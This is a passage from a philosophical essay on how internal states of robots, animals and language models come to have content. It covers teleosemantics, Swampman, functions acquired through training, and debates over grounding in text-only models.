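The robot's equations contain no term for the lamp. The error is the difference between the light reading the robot predicted and the one it received. A critic could say that such a system only checks sensations against sensations, so its states are at most about sensations.

Buckner has a good reply. Feathers, quacking and floating go together because there are ducks, so a system that predicts one from another will keep making errors until its state tracks ducks fairly closely. The system compares its predictions with its inputs internally, but whether a revision succeeds depends on the world outside it. This reply doesn't cover someone wearing a perfect virtual reality headset, who would never receive an error.

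Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, gives action a special role in connecting representations to objects. A robot that maps its surroundings can treat its map and its own position as uncertain, but it has to assume that it issued a given command. Given that assumption, it can test a hypothesis about an object by acting on it, for instance by trying to put something into a possible container. Gluck and Myers's network, by contrast, needs no commands, so someone who bases content on prediction alone has no obvious reason to require a body that moves.

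But Windridge also points out that a robot can't distinguish a systematic scrambling of its commands from a corresponding scrambling of the world. Suppose someone swaps the wires to the charging robot's wheels and rebuilds the pen as its mirror image. The command for a left turn now produces a right turn, and the lamp is on the right, so every reading and error is the same as before. Prediction errors therefore can't make L about the left rather than the right. Evans and Grush can account for the difference, because the robot now moves the other way.

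### Could a thermostat qualify?

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting and turns on the heating when the two differ. If detecting an error were enough for content, every thermostat would have content.

Neither Pezzulo nor Buckner has to accept this, because the thermostat's error changes the room but not the thermostat, which predicts nothing and has no model to run offline. A more sophisticated thermostat is harder to exclude. It could predict how much an hour's heating will warm the house, correct its estimate each day with the robot's three equations, and use the estimate at night to decide when to start the boiler. That comes close to Pezzulo's requirement that a representation be usable apart from the action at hand. Buckner could object that the device only adjusts a number, whereas a raven can find new signs of the same thing. One could also accept that the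 device represents how fast the house warms up. Such modest content doesn't give the thermostat beliefs about its owners. Having a world model also need not be a mark of life, since theorists have proved that sufficiently general agents must contain one.

Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, thinks that theories based on guiding action count too many states as representations. A creature might have an internal switch that makes it approach in one position and flee in the other. If the first position normally guides it towards food, such a theory can give that position the content "food here, now". Gładziejewski objects that some of the states these theories include have no recognisable representational function, so calling them representations explains nothing. The switch seems to be an example. Gładziejewski therefore proposes that a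 representation must also correspond in some way to what it represents, in addition to guiding action. The robot's w might meet this requirement, since it comes to match the real slope of the light and the robot's predictions depend on the match, but L on its own probably would not.

Bickhard, in *The Interactivist Model*, offers a different way to exclude thermostats. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it can do nothing else if the wax runs out. A bacterium that swims while the sugar gets stronger and tumbles when it gets weaker can switch between ways of keeping itself going. For Bickhard, something serves a function if it helps keep such a process in existence, and representation is one such function. A thermostat's existence doesn't depend on the room's temperature. The charging robot is a closer case because it stops when its battery is flat, but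 it can then sit on a shelf for a year and start again. By this standard, a bacterium can't do that unless something keeps its processes going. If the robot fails the test, the reason is what it is made of and how it lasts, so a better forward model would make no difference.

Buckner also needs a standard of function, because the definition of forward-looking content covers only error correction that works *properly*. Suppose a fault reverses the sign of e in the robot's third equation. After the first turn, w goes from 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.4, after the next it reaches 0.75, and the predictions keep getting worse. We can call this a fault, rather than just a different way of changing w, only if we can say what the learning procedure is for. Bickhard would look to what the procedure now contributes to the system's survival. The usual alternative is to look to the past effects that explain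 why the system has the procedure.

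## Content from a history of learning by feedback

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. An etiological function is a past effect that explains why selection or learning kept a part. A part can have a function without being able to perform it. A pineal gland that has stopped secreting melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we call the gland faulty. The function therefore gives us the standard we needed when someone swapped the wires to the robot's wheels, because it stays the same when behaviour changes.

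Teleosemantic theories derive the content of representations from functions, usually etiological ones, so their defenders have to say which past effects count. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) repeats Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people is not the leak's function. Most theorists therefore require a process of selection or learning, though they disagree about which processes qualify.

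### Dretske and the red pellets

Fred Dretske's theory starts from correlation. In its strict form, a state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, C always holds when R occurs:

P(C | R) = 1

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Dretske's example of a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, so a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels rang them, the bell would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication can't be wrong, so it isn't yet representation. For Dretske, a state represents a condition when its *function* is to indicate that condition, which leaves room for error because things don't always perform their functions.

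Learning can give a state this function. Butlin's example is a bird whose visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. At first the state has no special connection with pecking. While exploring, the bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty, and gradually learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Butlin sets out three conditions that the case meets:

1. Internal states of type R correlate with a feature of the environment.
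2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with that feature.

The third condition matters most. If R had come on at random, pecking in response to it would rarely have gotten the bird a pellet, and the bird would not have learned to do it. The bird learned this response because R indicated red pellets, so R now represents them. If the bird later pecks at a red bead in response to R, R has misrepresented the bead as a pellet.

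Dretske also distinguishes a triggering cause from a structuring cause. Activity in the bird's brain triggers each peck, while the past correlation with pellets explains why that activity leads to pecking. The distinction partly answers Robertson and Hutto's objection that a state's physical structure would move the muscles in the same way whatever its content. The correlation behind the content explains how the bird came to have this connection rather than another, even though the content itself doesn't move the beak.

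Perfect correlation is too strict a requirement for a learner, but relaxing it allows too many candidate contents. This dilemma led Buckner to look to the future course of learning instead. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concluded that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

### What the user of a state needs

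Ruth Millikan bases a state's content on how a system uses the state rather than on what it indicates. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers, which Millikan calls the signal's consumers, dive. The signal's content is the condition that had to hold on past occasions for the consumers' response to help preserve that way of responding. Diving helped when there was danger, so the slap means danger. This is true even if most slaps were false alarms, provided that danger was present often enough for diving to be preserved as a response.

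David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses are appropriate to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the calls represent those predators. The consumer of a representation may also be another part of the same animal's brain, such as the system that controls a frog's tongue.

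Dretske's and Millikan's theories differ on what a state means in a case that Stephen Stich uses to explain Dretske. A rat learns that pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. For Dretske, the state that makes the rat press comes to mean that the light is on. Millikan's approach seems to favour "pressing the bar will bring food", because the light by itself never benefited the rat.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics assumes a system already organised to use its states. Such a theory could explain why a state has one content and not another without explaining how representations arose at all. The objection is fair, but the circuit that turns the charging robot's wheels already uses L. It remains doubtful whether such a simple user is enough.

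### Beliefs and successful actions

Success semantics is the theory that a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it causes succeed. In Papineau's version, if a belief causes someone who wants food to go to the fridge, and going there will satisfy the desire only if the fridge contains food, then the belief's content is that the fridge contains food. Papineau explains the desire's content by selection. A desire for food is one that selection favoured because it led to food.

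This account works less well for desires that nobody has had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. No past selection favoured this desire, so it should have no content the first time someone has it. Papineau can reply that new desires get their content from concepts that already figure in older ones, but he then has to explain why some beliefs and desires get their content from their parts and others get it as wholes.

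Success also depends on more than one belief. The trip to the fridge will fail if the door is locked, but a belief that there is food in the fridge doesn't seem to be about locks. Bence Nanay argues in *Success semantics: the sequel* (2013) that the existing theory faces decisive objections, and keeps its core only for some very simple mental states that come immediately before an action.

Nicholas Shea's theory can define success for the charging robot even though the robot has no desires. As *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains it, an outcome counts as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition to produce them. Shea holds that three processes can do this: natural selection, contribution to the survival of an individual organism or system, and learning from feedback. The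 second is close to Bickhard's idea of function. The third fits the robot, whose left turns became more likely because they led to current.

### The frog's mistake

A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond that is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. The frog has made a mistake if the state that triggers the snap means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor argued that evolutionary history can't determine which of these the state means, because wherever flies and small dark things went together, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. This is the indeterminacy problem for teleosemantics, and a form of the disjunction problem.

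Defenders usually begin with the heart. Pumping and thumping always occurred together, but only pumping helped animals survive, so selection favoured hearts *for* pumping. A history of selection can therefore distinguish two properties that always occur together, as long as they have different effects. But this isn't enough for the frog, because ancestral frogs got food *by* snapping at small, dark, moving things, so being food and being small, dark and moving both contributed to their success.

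Karen Neander illustrates the difficulty with an imagined antelope gene. The gene changes the shape of haemoglobin, which increases oxygen uptake. This lets the antelopes graze higher up, where the summer pasture is richer, and so improves their health. Every step contributed to the gene's selection, so it is hard to say which step is its function. L's learning history contains the same kind of chain. The robot turned left, the light grew brighter, the robot came nearer to the lamp and then to the charger, and current flowed.

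Millikan takes the content to be the end of the chain that benefited the creature. Only food fed the frog, so its state means that there is food. By the same reasoning, L means that the charger is on the left, and the robot is wrong both when it follows a torch away from the charger and when it follows a lamp that someone has moved. This approach may make contents absurdly specific. An infected fly did the frog no good, nor did any fly when a crow was nearby, yet it is hard to believe that the frog's state represents anything about infections or crows.

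Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises another worry. These imaginary creatures are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy seeing red, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state then means, roughly, "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski thinks it plainly means "red", since a kimu would join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them, and might not recognise a snorf at close range.

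Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wants. It holds that a perceptual state represents the cause that selection shaped the system to respond to. The kimu's eyes respond to red and have never responded to the absence of snorf, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. The frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, so the frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing". That state is accurate when the frog sees the pellet, but it can still be wrong in other cases, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

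This theory has to explain why the frog's state isn't just about the light on its retina, which the eye also responds to. Neander answers that the eye responds to the light as a *means* of responding to the thing in front of it, and not the other way round. Applied to L, this rule favours the content "there is a light source on the left", which falls between the earlier candidates. Following a torch would then be no mistake, but L would misrepresent if a fault turned it on in the dark.

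Dretske's own reply used the example of ocean bacteria that steer by tiny internal magnets, which lead them down to mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. This looks like misrepresentation if the internal magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-poor mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested in 1986 that definite content requires a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, since no fixed list of cues could then be what the state is about. Buckner's ravens, which came to treat a peephole as a sign of a watching competitor, might qualify, but the robot with its single light sensor would not. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, so the list of cues is complete by then. The requirement also seems to deny definite content to inborn perception,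 and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

For very simple systems, it may be best to accept that content is partly unsettled, as Dennett does and as Papineau does for creatures without separate beliefs and desires. "Charger on the left" and "light source on the left" refer to different steps in one causal chain, and the robot can't respond to them differently. People are a harder case because someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object and not a pattern of light, or they wouldn't try to sit on it. A theory of human perception therefore has to rule out the light as what is represented.

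### Swampman

In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman, as the copy is known, walks home and talks philosophy with Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But neither selection nor learning shaped Swampman's brain, so on an etiological theory no part of it has a function. It follows that Swampman has no beliefs and does not see anything as being any particular way, which most people find very hard to accept.

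Many history-based theorists accept this conclusion about Swampman anyway. Dretske compares Swampman to a car that a junkyard storm assembles by accident, identical to his old Tercel except that the needle of its "petrol gauge" never moves. Nothing ever gave the gauge the function of measuring petrol, so it isn't broken, though we might want to say it is. In ordinary life, anything so intricate has a history of selection or design, so our habits of judgment may mislead us about an imaginary case without one.

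Millikan and Neander also argue that intuitions about Swampman are the wrong kind of evidence. People could recognise water before they knew its chemical composition, but a different liquid that looked and tasted the same still wouldn't have been water. Having content might likewise depend on a hidden fact about history. Some biological categories depend on history too, since an animal can't be another's offspring just by resembling it.

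Shea's version has a milder consequence. According to Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea holds that Swampman has no settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. This still leaves a problem about consciousness. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman could see red from the first moment, and it is hard to describe that experience without saying something *seems* red to him.

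Someone who attributes content mainly to predict behaviour may also see little reason to consider history, since attributing beliefs to Swampman would predict his behaviour as well as attributing them to Davidson would predict Davidson's. One participant in the online discussion *Dialogue on What It Means For something to Have A Function/Purpose* takes this view of "swamp hearts", arguing that they pump and that denying them the function of pumping misses the reason for caring about functions.

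Copying a trained network onto a new computer does not create a swamp case. Davidson's story depends on Swampman resembling him by accident, whereas the copied network has its connection strengths *because* training produced them in the original. A network whose connections fell into the same pattern by chance would be a real swamp case, but that is too unlikely to matter in practice.

### Training as a source of functions

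Butlin argues that training resembles selection because it preserves combinations of connection strengths that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned through supervised training to sort images into 1,000 categories. Suppose one pattern of activity inside it correlates with images of pandas. Training leads that pattern to produce the answer "panda" because of the correlation, so the pattern meets Dretske's three conditions.

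Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. Its programmers trained it to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of past cases. With other training data, the same starting network could have learned to judge people's political affiliation or favourite films. It is therefore natural to look to training to explain what "550" means, but the indeterminacy problem arises again. Training rewarded agreement with the assessors, whether or not they were right about who would repay. The score might therefore mean "unlikely to repay", or only "an assessor would give this person 550".

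Coelho Mollo raises a general form of this worry in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). Most current AI systems learn from texts and photographs made by people, so their states might represent human representations rather than the world. He also doubts whether network training is the kind of learning that can create the right functions. He thinks existing theories of representation are unlikely to apply to these systems unchanged. Philosophers could modify those theories, though it is unclear how far, or devise a new one for networks. The new theory might turn out to be the same as the modified one, or it might lose its connection with cognitive science.

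The charging robot avoids the first worry because its feedback came from a battery, not a person's label. Whether it avoids the second depends on how broadly we define selection. Natural selection sorts among organisms that already vary, whereas network training usually calculates how to adjust a single network. Justin Garson, writing about brains, has argued that selection doesn't require copying, only that some things last longer than others because of their effects. By that definition, it seems reasonable to count the robot's training as selection, since the robot tried various moves and kept those that led to current.

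### Functions from use

In a 2026 conference talk, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Iwan Williams proposes that functions in AI systems come from people's purposes. A system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training taught it only to predict the next word. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

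An obvious objection is that engineers often have no idea what the components of a trained network do, so they can't intend the components to do it. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates. But they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals serve that purpose by forming plates, so Williams holds that forming plates is their function. On this view, the users' intentions determine the overall task, and the functions of the parts depend on how they contribute to it.

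Williams sets three criteria for a theory of functions in AI systems. It should distinguish a component that malfunctions from one that merely does something different, allow for misrepresentation, and be relevant to what researchers want to explain when they attribute contents to a network's internals. Williams thinks etiological functions meet the first two criteria but not the third. Researchers who look inside a model usually want to know why it succeeds or fails at its present task, which may differ from the one it learned in training.

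Suppose someone buys the charging robot and uses it to find gaps in blackout blinds. On Williams's account, L now has the function of signalling which side daylight is coming from, so L misrepresents when the charger's lamp draws the robot away from the windows. On a training-based account like Millikan's, L still means "charger on the left", so it is accurate at the lamp and inaccurate at every gap. Although nothing in the robot has changed, the buyer will probably find Williams's description more useful.

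### Replies from training-based theorists

If L's content depended on usefulness to the buyer, it would change whenever someone found a new use for the robot, just as the drinks machine's content did when the machine moved to Panama. L's content would then be derived, even though the users never interpret L. Derived content may be all an engineer needs, but it can't show that a system's states are about anything independently of people's purposes.

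Williams could respond that training also depends on people's purposes, because the builder chose to count current as success. But the builder's wishes don't determine which effects explain the result. Homing spread among Floreano and Mondada's robots even though the experimenters' scoring did not reward it, and a history-based theory can still assign it a function.

Training-based theorists can also question the definition of a component's function. If a component has a function only when it contributes to the system's task, a broken component, which contributes nothing, seems to have no function to fail at. Williams speaks of a component failing to make its "characteristic" contribution, which suggests a comparison with what it usually does or used to do. If the comparison is with what it used to do, its function depends on history again. Williams could appeal instead to what intact components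 of that kind do now, but would have to explain what makes a component intact.

One reply about explanatory relevance is that the history that matters can be recent. Some theorists count only recent selection, because penguins' flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight. If a chatbot receives further training on answering questions, its recent history and its present use may largely match. The two would still differ for the robot at the blinds, which has learned nothing since it was sold.

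Another reply is that old training can affect how a network behaves now. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) tested 20 pairs of image-recognition networks. The two networks in each pair started out identical, learned the same tasks in opposite orders, and then went through the same final training. In 16 pairs, their performance ended up closely matched, but their internal activity still showed traces of the earlier order, and they disagreed on about 3 per cent of their predictions. Knowing how a network learned may therefore help predict its failures. But these traces are part of the network's present structure, and a network that acquired the same structure by accident would fail in the same cases. The experiment supports using history as evidence of what a network will do, but it doesn't show that history determines what the network's states are about.

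## Language models as a test of whether a body is needed

Theories that base content on learning history don't require the learner to have a body. Language models trained only on text are a useful test of this, because they have learned from feedback without seeing or touching anything. If their internal states can be about coconuts, then sensing and moving are not the only way to get content. Many current models also take in images or operate software, but the disagreement is sharpest over those that work only with text.

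Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the sceptics their best-known example in 2020. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Its messages about coconuts may seem sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

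### Five kinds of grounding

In the 2026 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations:

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | a state for "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word's representation and representations from the senses and movement | "football" and the look of a pitch or the feel of a kick |
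| Relational | a representation and others in the same system | "bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | two speakers' understanding of a conversation | asking someone to repeat an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | words and a store of facts | a program that looks up symptoms in a medical database |

Referential grounding is the closest to grounding as defined above, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is the only kind that can solve Harnad's problem. The other four kinds connect one representation with another. Linking "football" to a stored image of a pitch helps only if the image is already about pitches, and the facts in a database must already have content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

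This is a little unfair to Harnad, whose filters receive input from sensors, so the chain ends with horses and not with another representation. The final version seems to allow for this, since according to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, it also uses "sensorimotor grounding" to mean direct contact between a system's sensors or motors and the world. Such contact does reach the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière need a different argument against requiring it, namely that the connection can be indirect.

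### Grounding through feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept that state because carrying the information was useful.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can satisfy the first condition because people who deal with the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium, because they learned of it from others who had learned of it in turn. A language model is one more link in such a chain. They acknowledge that the model differs substantially from a person, because it depends on other people's contact with the world for everything.

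The second condition is harder to meet. Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching the text, so if most writers get a fact wrong, the model does better by getting it wrong too. Chatbot developers usually add another stage of training. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" and "Sydney", and human judges prefer the accurate one. Training then makes "Canberra" more probable and "Sydney" less probable. Over many such comparisons, it strengthens internal states that help the model give accurate answers. On this argument, those states acquire the function of carrying information about capitals. The model can still get a capital wrong, but that would now be misrepresentation rather than a sign that its states lack content.

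The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that this extra training is too marginal to determine whether a model has content, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system has content doesn't depend on how impressive it is. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without doing anything impressive, and a system could do impressive things without any contentful states. This reply seems right. Further training can also give an old state a new function by keeping it in use, as recent selection does for a penguin's flippers.

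The judges are a bigger problem. A judge who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer, so the judge's approval strengthens a state whether or not the answer is true. The state's content might then be "a judge would accept this", just as SmartCredit's score might only predict what an assessor would say. Defenders can answer that judges mostly approve of accurate answers because they are accurate, but where judges reliably err, training reinforces their errors. Developers can avoid this problem when a program checks the answers, for example by running the model's code, so the case for content about code is stronger than the case for content about coconuts.

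Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello games. Researchers found patterns in its activity that marked each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the pattern for one square, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. It apparently tracked the board because doing so helped it predict moves. But a game of Othello can exist entirely as a list of moves, so tracking its board is a much smaller step beyond text than tracking dogs would be.

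### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that images or a body are sufficient for content about the world. They doubt that CLIP, a 2021 model trained to match photographs with their captions, acquired such content, because its training rewarded only correct matches. This fits poorly with what they say about Othello-GPT. If tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves, tracking dogs may be an efficient way to match photographs of dogs with their captions.

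Their robot example is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request into steps and a separate controller carries them out. When someone who has spilled a drink asks for help, the robot looks for a sponge. If it drops the sponge, nothing in the language model changes, so the body adds nothing to the content of the model's states. Few sensorimotor theorists would disagree, though, since O'Regan and Noë's missile had to be tuned to the effects of its own movements, and SayCan's language model isn't. They dispute a different claim, that a body is unnecessary.

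Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, are different because their training combines images and language with records of movement and of the robot's own posture. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training keeps some of the models' states because those states help choose actions that bring about a certain result. Sensorimotor theorists could accept such states too. But where training only copies recorded movements, it compares the model's command with the recording, not with the result of the action, such as what happened to a cup.

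### Harnad's first thousand words

Harnad thinks that any learner must first ground some words through its own senses and actions, and that text-only models have not done this. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a correspondent suggests that models are grounded through other people's experience, as a blind person's knowledge of colour is. Harnad replies that blind people can learn about colour from descriptions because they have already grounded enough other words through their senses and actions. He calls this earlier step direct grounding, and calls learning from descriptions indirect grounding.

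Harnad reports that research on dictionaries suggests someone with about 1,000 directly grounded words could learn all the others in a dictionary from definitions. The first thousand must be learned some other way, because their definitions would only lead to other words the learner doesn't know. Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* proposes trial and error, in which a learner does the right or wrong thing with members of a category and is corrected. A text-only model has no grounded words, so on this view it can't learn meanings from definitions either, though a reader who does have them can still learn from its output, as from a dictionary.

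This disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Harnad asks whether a model understands its words, and holds that understanding feels like something. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a model's states are about things. Harnad rejects that weaker claim too, because he thinks the connection a state needs in order to be about apples is the capacity to recognise and handle them.

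The dictionary argument shows that a learner with only definitions could never work out what the words mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't say that the model works anything out. On their account, the chain of words ends with people who handle apples, and training gives the model's states a function that depends on that chain. Harnad therefore needs a further reason why the chain must end inside the learner. Still, content acquired this way comes without the ability to pick out an apple, which we normally expect of someone who knows what an apple is.

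### Using other people's grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem by using text whose authors had already solved it. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person consults reliable text and interprets it. A model receives a prompt and produces an output, which a person then interprets. For a question h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from the text, and P_AI(h) the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

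P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every claim in the second set is also in the first. Any claim outside the first set is a hallucination. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, its answer would have been unsound even if it had also stated the real one.

People also have a direct relation to the world through experience, and Floridi and colleagues include this relation in their diagram for people but not for models. However, their definition of soundness does not use that relation, and a person who misread the policy would fail the same test. The mathematics therefore describes when a model is reliable but does not show that its states lack content. Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept that a text-only model has no direct relation to the world.

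The philosophical argument is that a model learns that people *say* Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. Floridi and colleagues allow that a model's states might track features of the world, but call this tracking parasitic on human grounding. That dependence does not make the content derived in the sense used here. A pupil's belief about uranium comes from a teacher but stays about uranium whatever the teacher later thinks, whereas the content of the drinks machine's state changed with its owners. They also argue that human readers supply the meaning of a model's output. That may be true of the printed sentence, but the model's internal states shape the sentence before anyone reads it.

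Harnad agrees that models lack grounding but objects to the word "circumvent". He says the models are cheating, using nearly everything people have written as crib notes. He also considers experience too weak a relation for grounding, which he says requires doing things with objects, not just receiving input from them.

### Internal maps

Some philosophers try to explain content through structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. Piccinini and Hetherington appealed to this kind of correspondence. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" is most active at a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. In some models of navigation, rats use this arrangement to find short routes.

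Language models contain similar correspondences. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words for similar colours tended to produce similar patterns of activity, though the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes, small programs that extract a piece of information from a network, to read the locations of places and the dates of events from models' activity.

Iwan Williams examines such findings in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Structural correspondences are too common to give internal states content by themselves. The slightly different hues of someone's neurons might happen to match some pattern in their surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to those hues. Activity in a frog's brain might match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches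 flies. Williams therefore requires that the system's processing respond to the relations among its internal states, and that the correspondence help explain the system's success.

There is some evidence that models meet the first requirement. Merullo and colleagues found that a model answered "Warsaw" instead of "Poland" after one of its layers added a list of numbers to its activity. Adding the same list when the model was about to answer "China" tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and often only made the right city more probable.

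The second requirement depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses training history to decide which task a model has. Prediction training favours probable words, while training on human judgments can favour accurate answers. So structural correspondence doesn't replace history as a source of content, because history is still needed to determine what counts as success.

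Williams also proposes an experiment using cases where the geography of capitals differs from the statistics of words. For example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activity to match the geography or the word statistics more closely and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023. When they moved a model's activity for a city away from the pattern that fitted the city's real coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activity closer to that pattern helped slightly. But they did not test word statistics as an alternative, and they scored the answers for truth although the models had learned only from prediction. The result suggests that models use these internal maps, but it leaves open whether the maps represent the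 world or how people write about it.

### Acting without a physical body

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) separates having a body from interacting with an environment. It defines embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on something outside them. Its example is a language model that browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Told to earn a certain sum by a deadline, the model might sell code fixes and data processing, find out which pays better and do more of that. A human helper follows the model's direct instructions but contributes no ideas.

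Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that none of these requires a physical body. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. Their example is more useful as a case about content. The agent in it changes what it receives next, in lawful ways, by acting. For example, a file it deletes will be missing from the next listing. This closely resembles a sensorimotor contingency. Someone who bases content on such laws could accept that the agent's states are about files while denying that they are about coconuts. Evans's account of spatial content would still not apply, because the agent has no left or right.

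Rhee divides reference into kinds instead. Rhee holds that referring to Paris involves a profile of descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings and ways of accepting correction. A model that can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas has the parts of this profile that language can pass on, but not the perceptions or memories. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative, language-mediated form of reference. On this view, the difference between people and models is partly one of degree. The view doesn't explain what makes a profile about Paris. To explain that, Rhee relies on much the same chain from the world to text that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe.

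Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, reserves grounding for organisms that encounter a world they care about, and holds that simple minds can achieve it without representational content. By that definition, text-only models are ungrounded. But if grounding in this sense can occur without content, being ungrounded doesn't show that these models lack content.

### How people and models rate words

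In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how far language alone can reproduce human concepts by comparing models' and people's ratings of about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Some scales measured qualities such as how pleasant a word is, while others measured how strongly people experience a thing through each sense or through actions with body parts such as the hand or foot.

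Models agreed with people most on the non-sensorimotor scales, less on the sensory scales and least on the movement scales. Models also trained on images were closer to people on the visual scales. This is roughly what we would expect if text conveys some aspects of human concepts better than others. The models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Wu and colleagues found that further training on human sensorimotor ratings narrows the gap between models' ratings and people's. This training gives a model more information about how people answer, but no new senses. Close agreement with human ratings therefore can't show that a model has sensorimotor grounding.

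Poor agreement between a model's ratings and human ratings can't show that the model's states are about nothing, either. A person blind from birth may have a very different concept of red from a sighted person's, but both can think about red. And a model that underrates the role of the feet in dancing is mistaken about dancing only if its state is about dancing. The model's answers differ from ours, but its states could still have different content, the same content or none.

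Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility of different content. A model's training is so unlike a human life that its states might track features of the world that people have no concept for. Rating studies would probably miss such states, because they cover only things people already have words for.

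## Which kinds of learning give a system goals

A language model could have states that are about coconuts without having the goal of getting coconuts, or any other goal. Having a goal requires something more, and an influential proposal from the 1940s was that this is feedback.

### Purpose as the correction of error

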